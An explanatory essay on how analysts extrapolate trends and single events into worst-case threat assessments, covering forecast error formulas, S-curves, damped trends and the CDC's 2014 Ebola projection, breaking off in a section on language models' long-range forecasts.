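# Extrapolating Trends and Single Episodes into Worst-Case Threat Assessments

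## Trends, episodes, threats and worst cases

A threat assessment is a judgement of the harm that an actor or a technology may cause. Intelligence agencies write them about foreign armies and terrorist groups, and technology forecasters write them about inventions whose effects nobody has seen yet. Emergency planners do similar work for epidemics and floods. Analysts often have little evidence, perhaps a few years of measurements or one alarming event, but must still tell a minister or a company board how bad things could get. Many extrapolate from this evidence to the most harmful outcome they can defend.

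A trend is a pattern in repeated measurements of the same quantity, such as the number of burglaries in a city each year. An episode is a single event, such as one burglary in which the thieves emptied a bank vault. Trend extrapolation means continuing a pattern fitted to past measurements beyond the last measurement, and the forecast span is how far beyond it the analyst goes. An episode has no pattern to continue, so it shows that something can happen but not how often.

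### Growth and doubling time

An extrapolation depends heavily on whether growth is linear or exponential. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. If a city has 100 burglaries a year and the number rises by 10 each year, it will have 200 a year after ten years and 400 after thirty. If the number rises by 10 per cent each year instead, it will have about 259 after ten years, which is not so different, but about 1,745 after thirty.

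The doubling time is the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. At 10 per cent growth a year, it is a little over seven years. Over a span *t*, a quantity with doubling time *T* grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t/T*, so small errors in the doubling time become large errors in the result. A quantity that doubles every twelve months grows 1,024-fold in ten years, while one that doubles every fifteen months doubles only eight times and grows 256-fold. An analyst who misjudges the doubling time by those three months gets the ten-year figure wrong by a factor of four.

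### Projection, forecast and scenario

A projection is a statement of what follows if stated assumptions hold, without claiming that they will. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, with a probability or a range attached. "If burglaries keep doubling every year, the city will have 800 in three years" is a projection. Without the "if" clause, it becomes a rather bold forecast.

The IPCC (2018), the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, separates projections from predictions because projections rest on assumptions about society and technology "that may or may not be realised". In its *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, the panel calls a projection a forecast once someone has labelled it "most likely". It defines a scenario as a coherent and plausible description of one possible future, which may include a projection. The IPCC (2007) noted that some researchers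 use "scenario" more loosely, to mean their best guess.

Forecasters often express a range in percentiles. A percentile is the value below which a given percentage of outcomes falls. If a forecaster puts the 95th percentile of next year's burglaries at 150, she believes there is a 5 per cent chance of 150 or more. The outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the 50th percentile, or median.

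### Threat assessments

Herbert Lin, in *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace* (2012), divides a threat assessment into three parts: the effects if an adversary exploited a weakness, the feasibility of doing so for that adversary, and the likelihood that the adversary will do it. Feasibility depends on the adversary's capability and the target's vulnerability, while likelihood depends heavily on intention. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010) also separates intent from capability in its terminology, under which an adversary may intend harm without being capable of it and becomes a threat only with both.

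These parts call for different evidence, and analysts usually know least about intention. Lin argues that scarce information pushes them towards the worst case. Many believe they have a duty to tell policymakers the greatest harm that could occur. They also tend to assume that the attacker has every weapon it could have and makes no mistakes, while their own side, whose habits they know, performs as usual. Lin points out that an attacker evenly matched with the defender will always come out ahead under these assumptions. Fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union grew from a similar shortage of facts. Lin accepts that the pessimists may still be right, since an adversary's real intentions may be as bleak as the worst-case reading of them.

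### Why "the worst case" has no size of its own

The worst case is the most harmful outcome possible under a stated set of assumptions. Without stated assumptions it has no definite size, because someone can always describe a worse outcome by dropping another assumption. If river defences hold during a flood, the worst case may be some wet cellars. If they can fail, it is a flooded district, and it is worse still if they can fail at night with the bridges already down.

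A percentile does not identify the worst possible outcome. If a planner calls the 95th percentile of flood damage the worst case, one outcome in twenty is still at least that bad. The 99th percentile is higher and the 99.9th higher still, and if damage has no known upper limit, someone has to choose where to stop.

The British government plans against a "reasonable worst case", which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as "the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes". For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, the government assumes that half the population falls ill, though the true share could be higher or lower. It puts the likelihood at between 5 and 25 per cent over five years, the period it uses for all non-malicious risks. For malicious risks such as cyber attacks, it uses two years because these threats change faster.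 Readers therefore need to know the period to interpret the likelihood of a reasonable worst case.

A reasonable worst case is a planning tool. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) states that such a scenario does not predict what is most likely to happen, and it assesses the scenario's likelihood and impact separately. In guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials ask the owner of each risk for a "challenging yet plausible" version of it, with enough detail to compare it with other risks. That comparison would be worthless if departments differed in how far-fetched a scenario they allowed.

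US federal agencies once had to prepare a "worst case analysis" when they faced an important uncertainty about a project's environmental effects. The Council on Environmental Quality (1986) rescinded that requirement and excluded analysis based on "pure conjecture". People can still disagree about what counts as "conjecture" or "plausible". In *What's the worst case?* (2010), the philosopher Gregor Betz asks what would justify the claim that an outcome is possible, let alone that it is the worst one, when nobody can attach reliable probabilities to outcomes.

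Planners can exaggerate the worst case, but they also set it too low. *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz, 2016) describes a family of mistakes in which people neglect relevant possibilities and so underestimate the range of uncertainty. Engineers designed the flood defences of New Orleans for a storm of a chosen severity. During Hurricane Katrina, the water rose above the design level in some places, and in others the defences collapsed before the water reached that level because the soil was weaker than the engineers had expected (National Academies, *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis*, 2010).

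### An invented example

Suppose that a ministry counts attacks on the computer networks of small firms and records 10 in the first year, 20 in the second and 40 in the third. An analyst infers that attacks double every year and projects 80, 160 and then 320 for the next three years. The costliest attack so far did $50 million of damage. The analyst assumes that each of the 320 attacks will do the same, which gives $16 billion of damage a year. The minister who ordered the work receives this figure as "the threat", although she is worried about power stations and the ministry counted only attacks on small firms.

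The multiplication is correct. To get from three counts to a decision, though, the analyst and the minister need five separate inferences:

1. The measurement is valid: the counts reflect how many attacks took place.
2. The trend continues over the whole forecast span.
3. The result carries over from small firms to power stations.
4. The severity is as assumed, at $50 million per attack.
5. The conclusion warrants action.

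Each can fail while the other four hold.

Recorded attacks can rise because reporting improves. If 40 attacks took place in each of the three years, but a new reporting law slowly took hold and firms reported a quarter of them in the first year, half in the second and all in the third, the ministry would record 10, 20 and 40 with no growth in attacks. The counts also depend on what the ministry classes as an attack. Lin complains that officials and journalists use "cyber-attack" for both sabotage and the theft of information, which is espionage, and that this overstates the danger. Counts can also understate the threat. If firms report one attack in ten every year, the doubling time is right but every count is a tenth of the true number.

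Even if the counts are accurate, many curves fit three points. Yearly doubling fits 10, 20 and 40 exactly and gives 320 three years after the last count. A curve whose yearly increase grows by 10 each time also fits exactly, but gives 160. The best-fitting straight line gives about 83. The analyst needs some reason beyond the counts to prefer the doubling, such as knowledge of how the attackers recruit or what their tools cost. Even a trend with a good explanation can break when people react to it, as they did after the projections of Ebola cases in 2014. Attackers may also find a cheaper method, in which case 320 is too low.

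Power stations differ from small firms, and not every attempted attack succeeds. In a worked calculation from DHS, an attack succeeds only if the staff fail to stop it, with probability 0.1, and the security equipment then fails too, with probability 0.3. The chance of success is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. If all 320 attackers turned to power stations with those defences, about ten would get through. The 0.3 is conditional on the staff having already failed. If intruders who get past the staff can usually switch off the equipment, it rises towards 1, and the number of successful attacks rises towards 32. Small firms' losses are very weak evidence about which of these numbers is closer to the truth, and they don't show whether the attackers have any interest in power stations.

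The $50 million is the cost of the most expensive of 70 attacks. If the average was $2 million, 320 attacks at that average would cost $640 million, one twenty-fifth of the reported total. The analyst has assumed that every new attack will cost as much as the worst one on record. Yet $50 million is also too low as a limit on any single attack. If the 320 new attacks come independently from the same distribution as the 70 old ones, the chance that at least one costs more than $50 million is 320 in 390, or 82 per cent.

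These doubts compound. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis* (2024) describes how to compute the probability of a scenario as a series of conditional probabilities, each taking the earlier steps as given. An analyst who is fairly confident in each of the four factual inferences, giving each an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about 41 per cent. The remaining 59 per cent includes some cases in which the harm is greater than the analyst reported.

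Whether to act is a separate question, because it depends on what action costs and achieves. DHS calls a risk unacceptable when the costs and benefits of reducing it further justify action. The same risk of $16 billion in damage can therefore be acceptable or unacceptable, depending on the remedy. For example, a protection programme might cost $1 billion a year and prevent half the damage. If the damage will be either $16 billion or almost nothing, the programme breaks even when the chance of the $16 billion is 12.5 per cent. If the damage will be $640 million, the programme loses money even when that damage is certain. In *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010), Schneier objects to people who imagine the worst outcome and then act as if it were certain. He argues that they look at only half of the cost-benefit equation. In this example, they would buy the programme without checking whether the chance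 of $16 billion in damage was at least 12.5 per cent.

A precaution can still be worthwhile when the estimate behind it is bad. Staff training that costs $20 million a year and prevents a tenth of the damage would save $64 million at the lower figure, so the minister could approve it without accepting the $16 billion estimate.

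## How far a measured trend can be projected

The analyst in the invented example projected 320 attacks from three yearly counts and gave no range around the figure. To estimate a range, the analyst has to know how much growth varies from year to year. The ministry's counts exactly doubled both times, so they show no variation, which taken literally would make 320 a certainty. Two yearly changes are too few to support that conclusion. The analyst needs a longer record or evidence from many similar trends, and researchers have collected a good deal of such evidence on the cost of technologies.

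### A random walk with drift

Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at a regular interval. Other writers have since widened "Moore's law" to technologies of many kinds, in the form that cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned this into a statistical model from which they could calculate the size of forecast errors. They work with the logarithm of cost, because a constant percentage change becomes a constant step on a logarithmic scale:

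*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*)

Here *y*(*t*) is the logarithm of cost in year *t*, the drift μ is the average yearly change in *y*, and *n*(*t*) is a random shock whose typical size (standard deviation) is *K*. This model is called a random walk with drift. Its shocks accumulate, so if cost ends this year 20 per cent above the trend, the forecast for every later year is 20 per cent higher. In the more familiar method of drawing a straight line through the points, one year's deviation does not carry over to the next.

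To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the latest value and add τ times the average past step. New shocks arrive in each of those years, and because they are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up to *K*²τ. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong. An average over *m* yearly changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and the forecaster repeats the same mistake in every year of the forecast span, which contributes *K*²τ²/*m*. The whole error therefore has

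variance = *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

Here *m* is the number of year-to-year changes, so *m* = 6 requires seven annual measurements. The two terms are equal when τ = *m*, meaning the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record goes back. Random shocks cause most of the error up to that point, after which most of it comes from misjudging the slope. A projection much longer than its record therefore mainly magnifies any error in the estimated slope, though no particular length makes it invalid.

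### The test on past forecasts

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting: they made forecasts from past dates, using only the data available up to then, and compared them with what happened. They had cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They made 6,391 forecasts, each based on only five yearly changes in cost and reaching up to twenty years ahead.

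The errors grew with the forecast span much as the formula predicts, but with independent shocks the formula understated the mean squared error by a factor of about two. In the real records a good year tends to follow a good year, so shocks build up faster than if they were independent. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this, and a value of 0.63 matched the errors at almost every span. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they chose the value to produce it, and estimating it from the individual records gives about 0.25. It is still some evidence, since one adjustable parameter could easily have failed to fit twenty different spans.

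The measured errors may also be too small because of how Farmer and Lafond selected technologies. They dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They judged improvement on the full record, including years that the hindcasts then treated as the future. A forecaster at the time could not have known which trends would last. However, the trend changed course in several of the 53 remaining records, so the measured errors already reflect some breaks.

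"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" uses 33 yearly changes in the price of solar panels, which fell by about 10 per cent a year. It estimates a roughly 5 per cent chance that a panel would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. A forecaster who simply extended the trend line would have given that outcome no chance.

### A worked example

Suppose a quantity has doubled every year on average over six yearly changes, and *K* is 0.3 in natural logarithms. The quantity then grows by a factor between 1.5 and 2.7 in about two years out of three. An analyst wants to know how large it will be in five years.

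The central projection is 2⁵, or 32 times today's value. The variance is 0.09 × (5 + 25/6) = 0.825, so the standard deviation is 0.91. A 95 per cent range extends 1.96 standard deviations to either side, which is 1.78 in natural logarithms, or a factor of 5.9. The range therefore runs from about 5 to 190 times today's value. If the analyst treats the slope as exactly known, the 25/6 term drops out and the range narrows to about 9 to 120.

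| Forecast span | Centre | 95% range | 95% range if the slope were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 1.1 to 3.8 | 1.1 to 3.6 |
| 3 years | 8 | 2.3 to 28 | 2.9 to 22 |
| 5 years | 32 | 5.4 to 190 | 8.6 to 119 |
| 10 years | 1,024 | 49 to 21,000 | 160 to 6,600 |

The upper limit of 190 is a worst case with a stated probability. If the model is right, the chance of a higher value is one in 40. As with flood damage, the planner has to choose how much risk to accept. A planner who accepts a chance of one in 100 should use 265 instead, and one who accepts only one in 1,000 should use 530.

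The range of 5 to 190 is also too narrow for most real cases, because it assumes that *K* is known, and an analyst usually has to estimate *K* from the same six changes. Farmer and Lafond show that the errors then follow Student's *t* distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal curve, and the range becomes about 3 to 330. Their correction for the tendency of good years to follow good years widens it to roughly 1.6 to 640, although they warn that the correction is only approximate for such short records.

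A *K* of 0.3 may be too low. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve quickly also improve less steadily, and the line they fitted to this pattern implies a *K* of about 0.55 for a cost that halves every year. If the same pattern holds for growing quantities, the steep trends that alarm people most are also the hardest to project. For a quantity that doubles every year, the original calculation would then give a range from 1.2 to over 800.

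### Moore's law and Wright's law

Under Moore's law, progress depends on time alone. In 1936 Theodore Wright used aircraft costs to propose that it depends on experience, with each doubling of the total number ever produced cutting the cost by the same percentage. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these two laws and four others on 62 technologies by hindcasting, which means using earlier data to predict later data that is already known. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. Another law, which combined time and production in one equation, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the researchers removed it from the comparison.

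The two leading laws, Wright's and Moore's, perform alike because production tends to grow exponentially. If total production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, the cost falls by 20 per cent every three years, and we cannot tell from the record whether time or production caused the fall. The laws make different predictions when production changes pace. If a government suddenly spends heavily on a technology, Wright's law implies that costs will fall faster, while Moore's law implies that they will keep falling at the same rate. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to decide between the laws.

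*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two laws' forecast errors mostly have the same sign and a similar size, so checking one law against the other offers little protection against error. Nagy and colleagues found that forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

A forecast for solar electricity, based on data that ended in 2009, shows how quickly uncertainty grows. The central forecast for 2020 was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 it was 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range fell by only 1 cent over those ten years, although the central forecast fell by two thirds.

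### Exponential growth and S-curves

All these calculations take it that growth stays exponential. Many processes instead follow an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then flattens towards a ceiling. The commonest S-curve is the logistic. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes it as exponential growth with a small term subtracted. If *A* is the growing quantity, *k* its early growth rate and *L* the ceiling, then

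growth per year = *kA* − *kA*²/*L*

The subtracted term reduces growth by 1 per cent when *A* is 1 per cent of the ceiling, and by half when *A* is half the ceiling. That halfway point is the inflection point, where absolute growth is fastest and begins to slow.

A quantity that starts at 1, doubles yearly at first and levels off at a ceiling of 1,000 follows an S-curve. After five years it reaches 31, compared with 32 for a pure exponential. An analyst whose data vary by a third from year to year cannot detect that 3 per cent gap, and a ceiling of 10,000 or a million would fit those five years equally well. The analyst can tell the curves apart only at about the time the exponential projection has already gone wrong. After ten years the S-curve reaches 506 and the exponential 1,024, and after fifteen they reach 970 and 32,768.

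Fitting an S-curve to early data does not solve the problem and introduces another error. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, warns that a fitted S-curve will flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. It reports a study that used 35,000 fits to simulated data to tabulate the uncertainty in the ceiling by the amount of noise and the share of the curve already observed. An analyst who extends an exponential may greatly overshoot, but a reassuringly low ceiling from a fitted S-curve may only be an artifact of the fitting method.

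*On the uncertainty of real-time predictions of epidemic growths* (2020) found that Covid-19 infections in Lombardy at first looked exponential, and that logistic fits became more stable only as later data came in. Even then, the fits predicted the next few days poorly. *Data analysis on Coronavirus spreading by macroscopic growth laws* (2020) fitted two kinds of S-curve to the Chinese figures late in the first wave. The logistic curve gave a final total of 80,276 cases, plus or minus 481, and a Gompertz curve, which flattens more gradually, gave 83,728, plus or minus 721. The two ranges do not overlap, and China had already counted about 81,900 cases, which was above the logistic range. The stated margins covered noise in the data but not the chance that the chosen curve was wrong.

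The same dispute has arisen over AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, and reported that this "time horizon" had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that the inflection point had already passed, in June 2025. METR's own S-curve fit had put it far in the future. Part of the disagreement may come from the method. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in hours, which gives most of the weight to the few longest time horizons, while METR worked with logarithms. Ge and colleagues write that data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or an S-curve, and that a forecaster needs some view of whether new breakthroughs will come. Their more detailed model, which treats reasoning as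 a separate technology with its own S-curve, gave much the same projections as METR's exponential until about July 2026.

### Why forecasters damp trends

Business forecasters faced a milder version of this problem decades ago. Gardner has recalled worrying about forecasts of demand for spare parts, which ran too high and left warehouses with excess stock. *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (Gardner and McKenzie, 1985) proposed a method that lets a trend fade as the forecast reaches further ahead. It multiplies the trend by a damping factor φ for the first step, φ² for the second, φ³ for the third, and so on. If sales rise by 10 a month and φ is 0.9, the forecast adds 9 in the first month and 8.1 in the second. After 18 months it has added about 76, where a straight line would have added 180, and it can never add more than 90.

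Gardner and McKenzie tested the damped trend on 1,001 business, economic and population series from the first of the large "M-competitions", forecasting competitions run by Makridakis and colleagues. The organisers had held back the last observations of each series to score every method on data it had not used. Damping made little difference one step ahead, where the average error was 8.3 per cent, compared with 8.7 per cent for a straight-line trend. Eighteen steps ahead, the errors were 21.7 and 24.8 per cent. Gardner and McKenzie called an exponential trend "probably a dangerous option" for automatic forecasting. A quarter of a century later, in *Why the damped trend works* (2011), they still described the damped trend as a benchmark that was hard for other methods to beat.

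Not every trend should be damped. Most of the yearly series in a subset of 111 had strong trends. On these series, the method left about 80 per cent of the trends undamped and did no better than a straight line. A rival system that damped every series produced forecasts well below the data when a strong trend continued. Farmer and Lafond's results are consistent with this. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to about eleven years ahead, but beyond that technologies improved slightly more slowly than forecast.

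The purpose of the forecast also matters. Gardner and McKenzie wanted the smallest average error, because a warehouse pays for parts nobody orders. In a threat assessment, an estimate that is too low may do much more harm than one that is too high. If the analyst in the worked example damped the yearly doubling by 0.9 on the logarithmic scale, the central projection would drop from 32 to about 13. That may well be the better central figure, but 32 and 190 remain possible, so the analyst should not lower the upper limit along with it. Forecasters have slowly given more attention to ranges too, and *The M4 Competition*, which covered 100,000 series, scored prediction intervals as well as single figures.

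### The choice of start date

In Farmer and Lafond's method, the estimated slope depends only on the first and last measurements in the chosen window, because those in between cancel out. Fitting a line by regression uses all the points, but those at the ends still affect the slope most.

If seven yearly measurements are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, the quantity doubles every year, and the five-year projection is 32 times the last value. If the first year had been a poor one, with a measurement of 0.5, the same period would contain seven doublings in six years, and the projection would rise to 57 times the last value. An analyst who started one year later would still get 32 times. Both would be honest readings of the same record, and someone who wanted an alarming or soothing figure could choose the start date to produce it.

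Fitting a trend to more years of data reduces the effect of unusual years. When Farmer and Lafond increased the window from 4 yearly changes to 16, forecast errors kept falling, which suggests that the underlying trends were fairly steady and that an analyst should normally use all the data. This advice fails when the underlying process has changed, because the old measurements no longer describe it. According to the encyclopedia article *Moore's law*, Moore predicted such a change in 1975, when he said that the complexity of chips would double every year until about 1980 and roughly every two years after that. He had engineering reasons for expecting the change, and without reasons of that kind a short window is hard to defend. An analyst can at least fit the trend from several start dates and publish all the results, so that readers can see whether a worst case depends on one of them.

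### "Every exponential ends"

People often answer an alarming projection by pointing out, correctly, that no exponential lasts forever. Gordon Moore agreed. eWeek quotes him telling a conference of chip engineers in February 2003 that "No exponential is forever". Yet *Moore's Law to rule for another decade* (Kanellos, 2003) reports that at the same conference he called another ten years of doubling "probably straightforward". *Moore's Law is dead, says Gordon Moore*, published forty years after he first described the trend, reports that he again said it could not continue forever but expected it to last another 10 to 20 years.

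The objection is true of every exponential at every moment, so it cannot show that one will end within the next five years. To get a date, an analyst needs a limit in the same units as the trend. Moore used the size of an atom, which he thought transistors would approach in two or three more generations of chips. For a share of a total, the limit is 100 per cent. Farmer and Lafond noted that solar energy had grown by 42.5 per cent a year for three decades while total energy use grew by 2.6 per cent, and that on those trends solar would supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027. It would pass 100 per cent in about 2032, so the trend had to break before then, and could break much earlier. A limit may also be too far above today's value to matter for the decision at hand.

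Suppose, though, that the objector persuades the analyst in the worked example that there is an even chance growth stops today. The chance of exceeding 190 times today's value falls by half, from 2.5 per cent to 1.25 per cent. The worst case, defined as the level with a 2.5 per cent chance of being exceeded, falls only from 190 to about 143 times today's value. Doubts about whether a trend will last should lower the central forecast a great deal but the worst case much less, unless the analyst is nearly certain that the trend will end soon.

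## Projections that assume nobody responds

Trends often stop because people act to stop them, and an alarming trend gives people more reason to act. When the process behind a trend changes and the old fit no longer applies, forecasters call this a regime change. Farmer and Lafond's formula accounts poorly for such changes because it assumes that shocks are as likely to raise a quantity as to lower it, whereas people who fear an epidemic nearly all try to slow it.

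An analyst may deliberately leave out the response. A minister deciding whether to pay for protection needs to know what will happen if she does nothing, so the analyst might estimate that there will be 320 attacks if nothing changes. Such a projection can be useful even if nobody expects it to come true, but it misleads readers who take it for a forecast, as many did during the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa.

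### The Ebola projection of September 2014

By 31 August 2014 the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 3,685 Ebola cases in West Africa, 2,914 of them in Liberia and Sierra Leone. On 23 September the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) released a projection for those two countries, *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues fitted a model to case reports through 28 August for Sierra Leone and 29 August for Liberia. Cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia, every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone, and about every 20 days in the two combined. Over the 144 days from 29 August to 20 January, doubling every 20 days multiplies cases by about 150, and doubling every 15 days by nearly 800.

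The model sorts patients into three groups by how many people they infect. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) later restated the rates. Over six infectious days, a patient at home without isolation infects 1.8 people (0.3 a day), a patient at home with precautions, including a safe burial if necessary, infects 0.18, and a patient in hospital infects 0.12. In late August about 10 per cent of patients were in hospital and 8 per cent were at home with precautions, so the average patient infected 1.5 others. If half of all patients were in the two safer groups, the average would fall just below one and the epidemic would shrink.

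Meltzer and colleagues also suspected that many patients were missing from the official count. Experts estimated that about 2.5 times as many hospital beds were occupied on 28 August as the model implied, so Meltzer and colleagues used 2.5 as a correction factor for missing cases. They applied it to both countries and to every date up to January, although it came from a comparison for Liberia on a single day.

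If trends continued, with no further intervention and no change in behaviour, the model gave 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after the correction. By mid-January the three worst-hit countries had recorded about 21,000. That total includes Guinea, which the projection left out because its cases had shown no clear pattern. CDC later compared projected and reported cases for 27 December, without the correction:

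| Country | Projected | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | 7,600 | 9,409 |

The figure for Liberia was 28 times too high, while Sierra Leone's was about a fifth too low. Liberia also accounts for nearly all of the 550,000, since one more doubling would bring its 226,000 most of the way to that total.

The model was fairly accurate at first, overestimating Liberia's cases on 9 September by 9 per cent and underestimating Sierra Leone's on 13 September by about 7 per cent. Two weeks of accuracy were little evidence about the next four months, because hardly anyone had had time to respond. Meltzer and colleagues listed this among their limitations and suggested that about three months might be a more appropriate limit for such projections. With a 20-day doubling time, that limit would have reduced the 550,000 to roughly 90,000, still about five times what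 the two countries had reported a month later.

The same publication contained scenarios with a response. In one, for Liberia, the share of patients in hospital or safer home settings began to rise on 24 August and reached 70 per cent by late December, and the epidemic was almost over by 20 January. Another set varied the date when hospitals began to take in more patients. If they began on 23 September, new cases peaked at 1,335 a day. If they began a month later, the peak was 4,178, and after a second month's delay there were 10,184 new cases a day on 20 January, when the model ended. Meltzer and colleagues wrote that the higher projections would "become very unlikely" as governments carried out the measures they had already announced.

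WHO published its own projection at almost the same time, in *Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa* (WHO Ebola Response Team, 2014). It also assumed no change in control measures but ran only to 2 November, when WHO expected more than 20,000 cases in the three countries. WHO had recorded 10,141 by 25 October, according to *What Factors Might Have Led to the Emergence of Ebola*, so the projection was about double the recorded count. The shorter forecast span explains much of the difference from CDC's result. Christopher Dye, WHO's head of strategy and a co-author, told Larson and Dosso (2014), in *Ebola cases to explode without drastic action*, that anyone who carried the projection on to 2 January would be "into hundreds of thousands".

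### How readers lost the condition

CDC's *Questions and Answers* gave 550,000 as the projected number of Ebola cases "without additional interventions or changes in community behavior". The headline of Sheridan (2014), *US warns Ebola could infect 1.4 million by 2015*, omits that condition and uses the larger estimate, though the article's first sentence calls the figure a worst-case scenario.

Some reporters also turned the two figures into a range. Infection Control Today wrote that CDC estimated "between 550,000 and 1.4 million cases". *WHO, CDC sketch varying Ebola projections* (2014), from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, needed an editor's note to explain that these were separate totals for reported and actual cases. The mistake matters because readers expect the lower end of a range to be the good outcome, but both figures were based on the assumption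 that nobody would respond. With a response, the model's epidemic was nearly over by the same date.

The label "worst case" was also slightly inaccurate, because a continued trend is the worst case only if transmission cannot speed up. Sierra Leone had passed its projected total by late December, despite the aid that had arrived by then.

Officials wanted the number to alarm people. Tom Frieden, CDC's director, used it to argue for immediate effort, telling reporters that a surge "now can break the back of the epidemic", as Live Science's *Ebola Epidemic* reported. A frightening projection paired with a remedy makes sense as a call for help, but it is much less useful for deciding how many beds to send, and where. If an official had divided beds according to the projected totals for 27 December, Liberia would have received thirty for every one in Sierra Leone. By the end of the epidemic,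 Sierra Leone had recorded more cases than Liberia, 14,124 to 10,675, according to *Managing emerging transnational public health security threats*.

### A self-defeating warning or a plain error

A self-defeating warning fails to come true because people believed it and acted. CDC has defended its projection on these grounds. In *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues write that the estimates helped persuade CDC's leaders and other US officials to recommend a rapid increase in aid, and that ten countries had given about $2.2 billion by March 2015. CDC's modellers are not neutral judges of their own work, but outside researchers partly agree. In *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*, Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017) call the early estimates a likely catalyst for the international response, but fault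 their assumption of exponential growth.

Cases in Liberia began to fall before the projection came out, so the pro­jection cannot be credited with the fall, though it could have raised a great deal of money. Weekly cases there peaked at about 600 in mid-September, by CDC's later account, and the projection was published on 23 September. Infected people take about six days on average to develop symptoms, so transmission must have slowed even earlier. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) attributed the gap between the old and new estimates to treatment units, home care kits and changed behaviour since the first estimates. Some of that response must have begun before the projection came out.

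An estimate of the cases prevented by isolation supports the same reading. CDC's modellers calculated that between 23 September and 31 October about 20 per cent of Liberian patients were in treatment units and 35 per cent were in community care centres or similar settings, and that these measures together prevented 9,097 cases. The combined 55 per cent is just above the 50 per cent at which the epidemic shrinks in the model. It also matches the Liberian scenario in which isolation began to improve on 24 August and 55 per cent of patients were in safer settings from late September. Liberia therefore looked like a country whose response had started a month before the warning.

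The 9,097 prevented cases explain at most two thirds of the gap between projected and reported cases. Meltzer and colleagues projected about 6,000 cases in Liberia by 30 September and 226,000 by 27 December. Steady exponential growth between those dates gives about 21,500 by 31 October. Liberia cannot have reported more than 8,012 by then, so the gap was at least 13,500. Earlier changes in behaviour may account for the rest of the gap, or the model may have been wrong about how Ebola spreads.

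Chowell and colleagues give reasons to think it was wrong. Ebola spreads mainly within families and at funerals, so an infected person soon runs out of close contacts to infect. In individual districts, cases rose for a few rounds of infection and then slowed. The disease reached new districts at different times, so the national totals, which add the districts together, still looked exponential. Growth was already slower than exponential by April 2014 in Guéckédou, the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, before any large-scale attention or help had arrived. However, people there may have begun to avoid the sick. WHO did not publish its district-level data until November 2014, so most modellers in September worked from the national totals.

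Most of the early models shared this fault. Chretien, Riley and George (2015), in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, found 22 models that assumed no additional response, and 18 of them overestimated the number of cases. Errors grew the further ahead the models forecast, as they do in forecasts of technology. Models that restrained future growth in some way had errors about 90 per cent smaller. These models would have done better whether cases fell because people responded or because growth was never exponential, so the comparison does not show which was the cause. It does suggest that modellers should include some slowing in either case.

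Comparing districts would give better evidence. If the warning worked through aid, cases should have fallen first where aid arrived first, and only after it arrived. If they fell at about the same stage everywhere, the projection was wrong about the disease or about how quickly local people would protect themselves. Researchers could also add the actual response to the original model and check whether it reproduces the observed cases. This would be a fair test only if they measured the response independently of the case counts.

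On the available evidence, the forecast for Liberia was mostly a plain error, because the condition "if nothing changes" was already false there when CDC published it. The defenders may still be right that publishing the number brought aid sooner and that this aid saved lives in Sierra Leone, where weekly cases did not peak until mid-November.

### Language models as extrapolators

Researchers have found a similar weakness in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested 29 models and found that the more capable ones made worse long-range forecasts when a series grew faster than linearly and might then break from that trend. They ranked the models by a general capability index, asked each for five percentiles of the future value, from the 10th to the 90th, and correlated the capability ranking with the accuracy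 ranking. A correlation of +1 means the most capable model forecast best and the rest followed in order, and −1 means the reverse.

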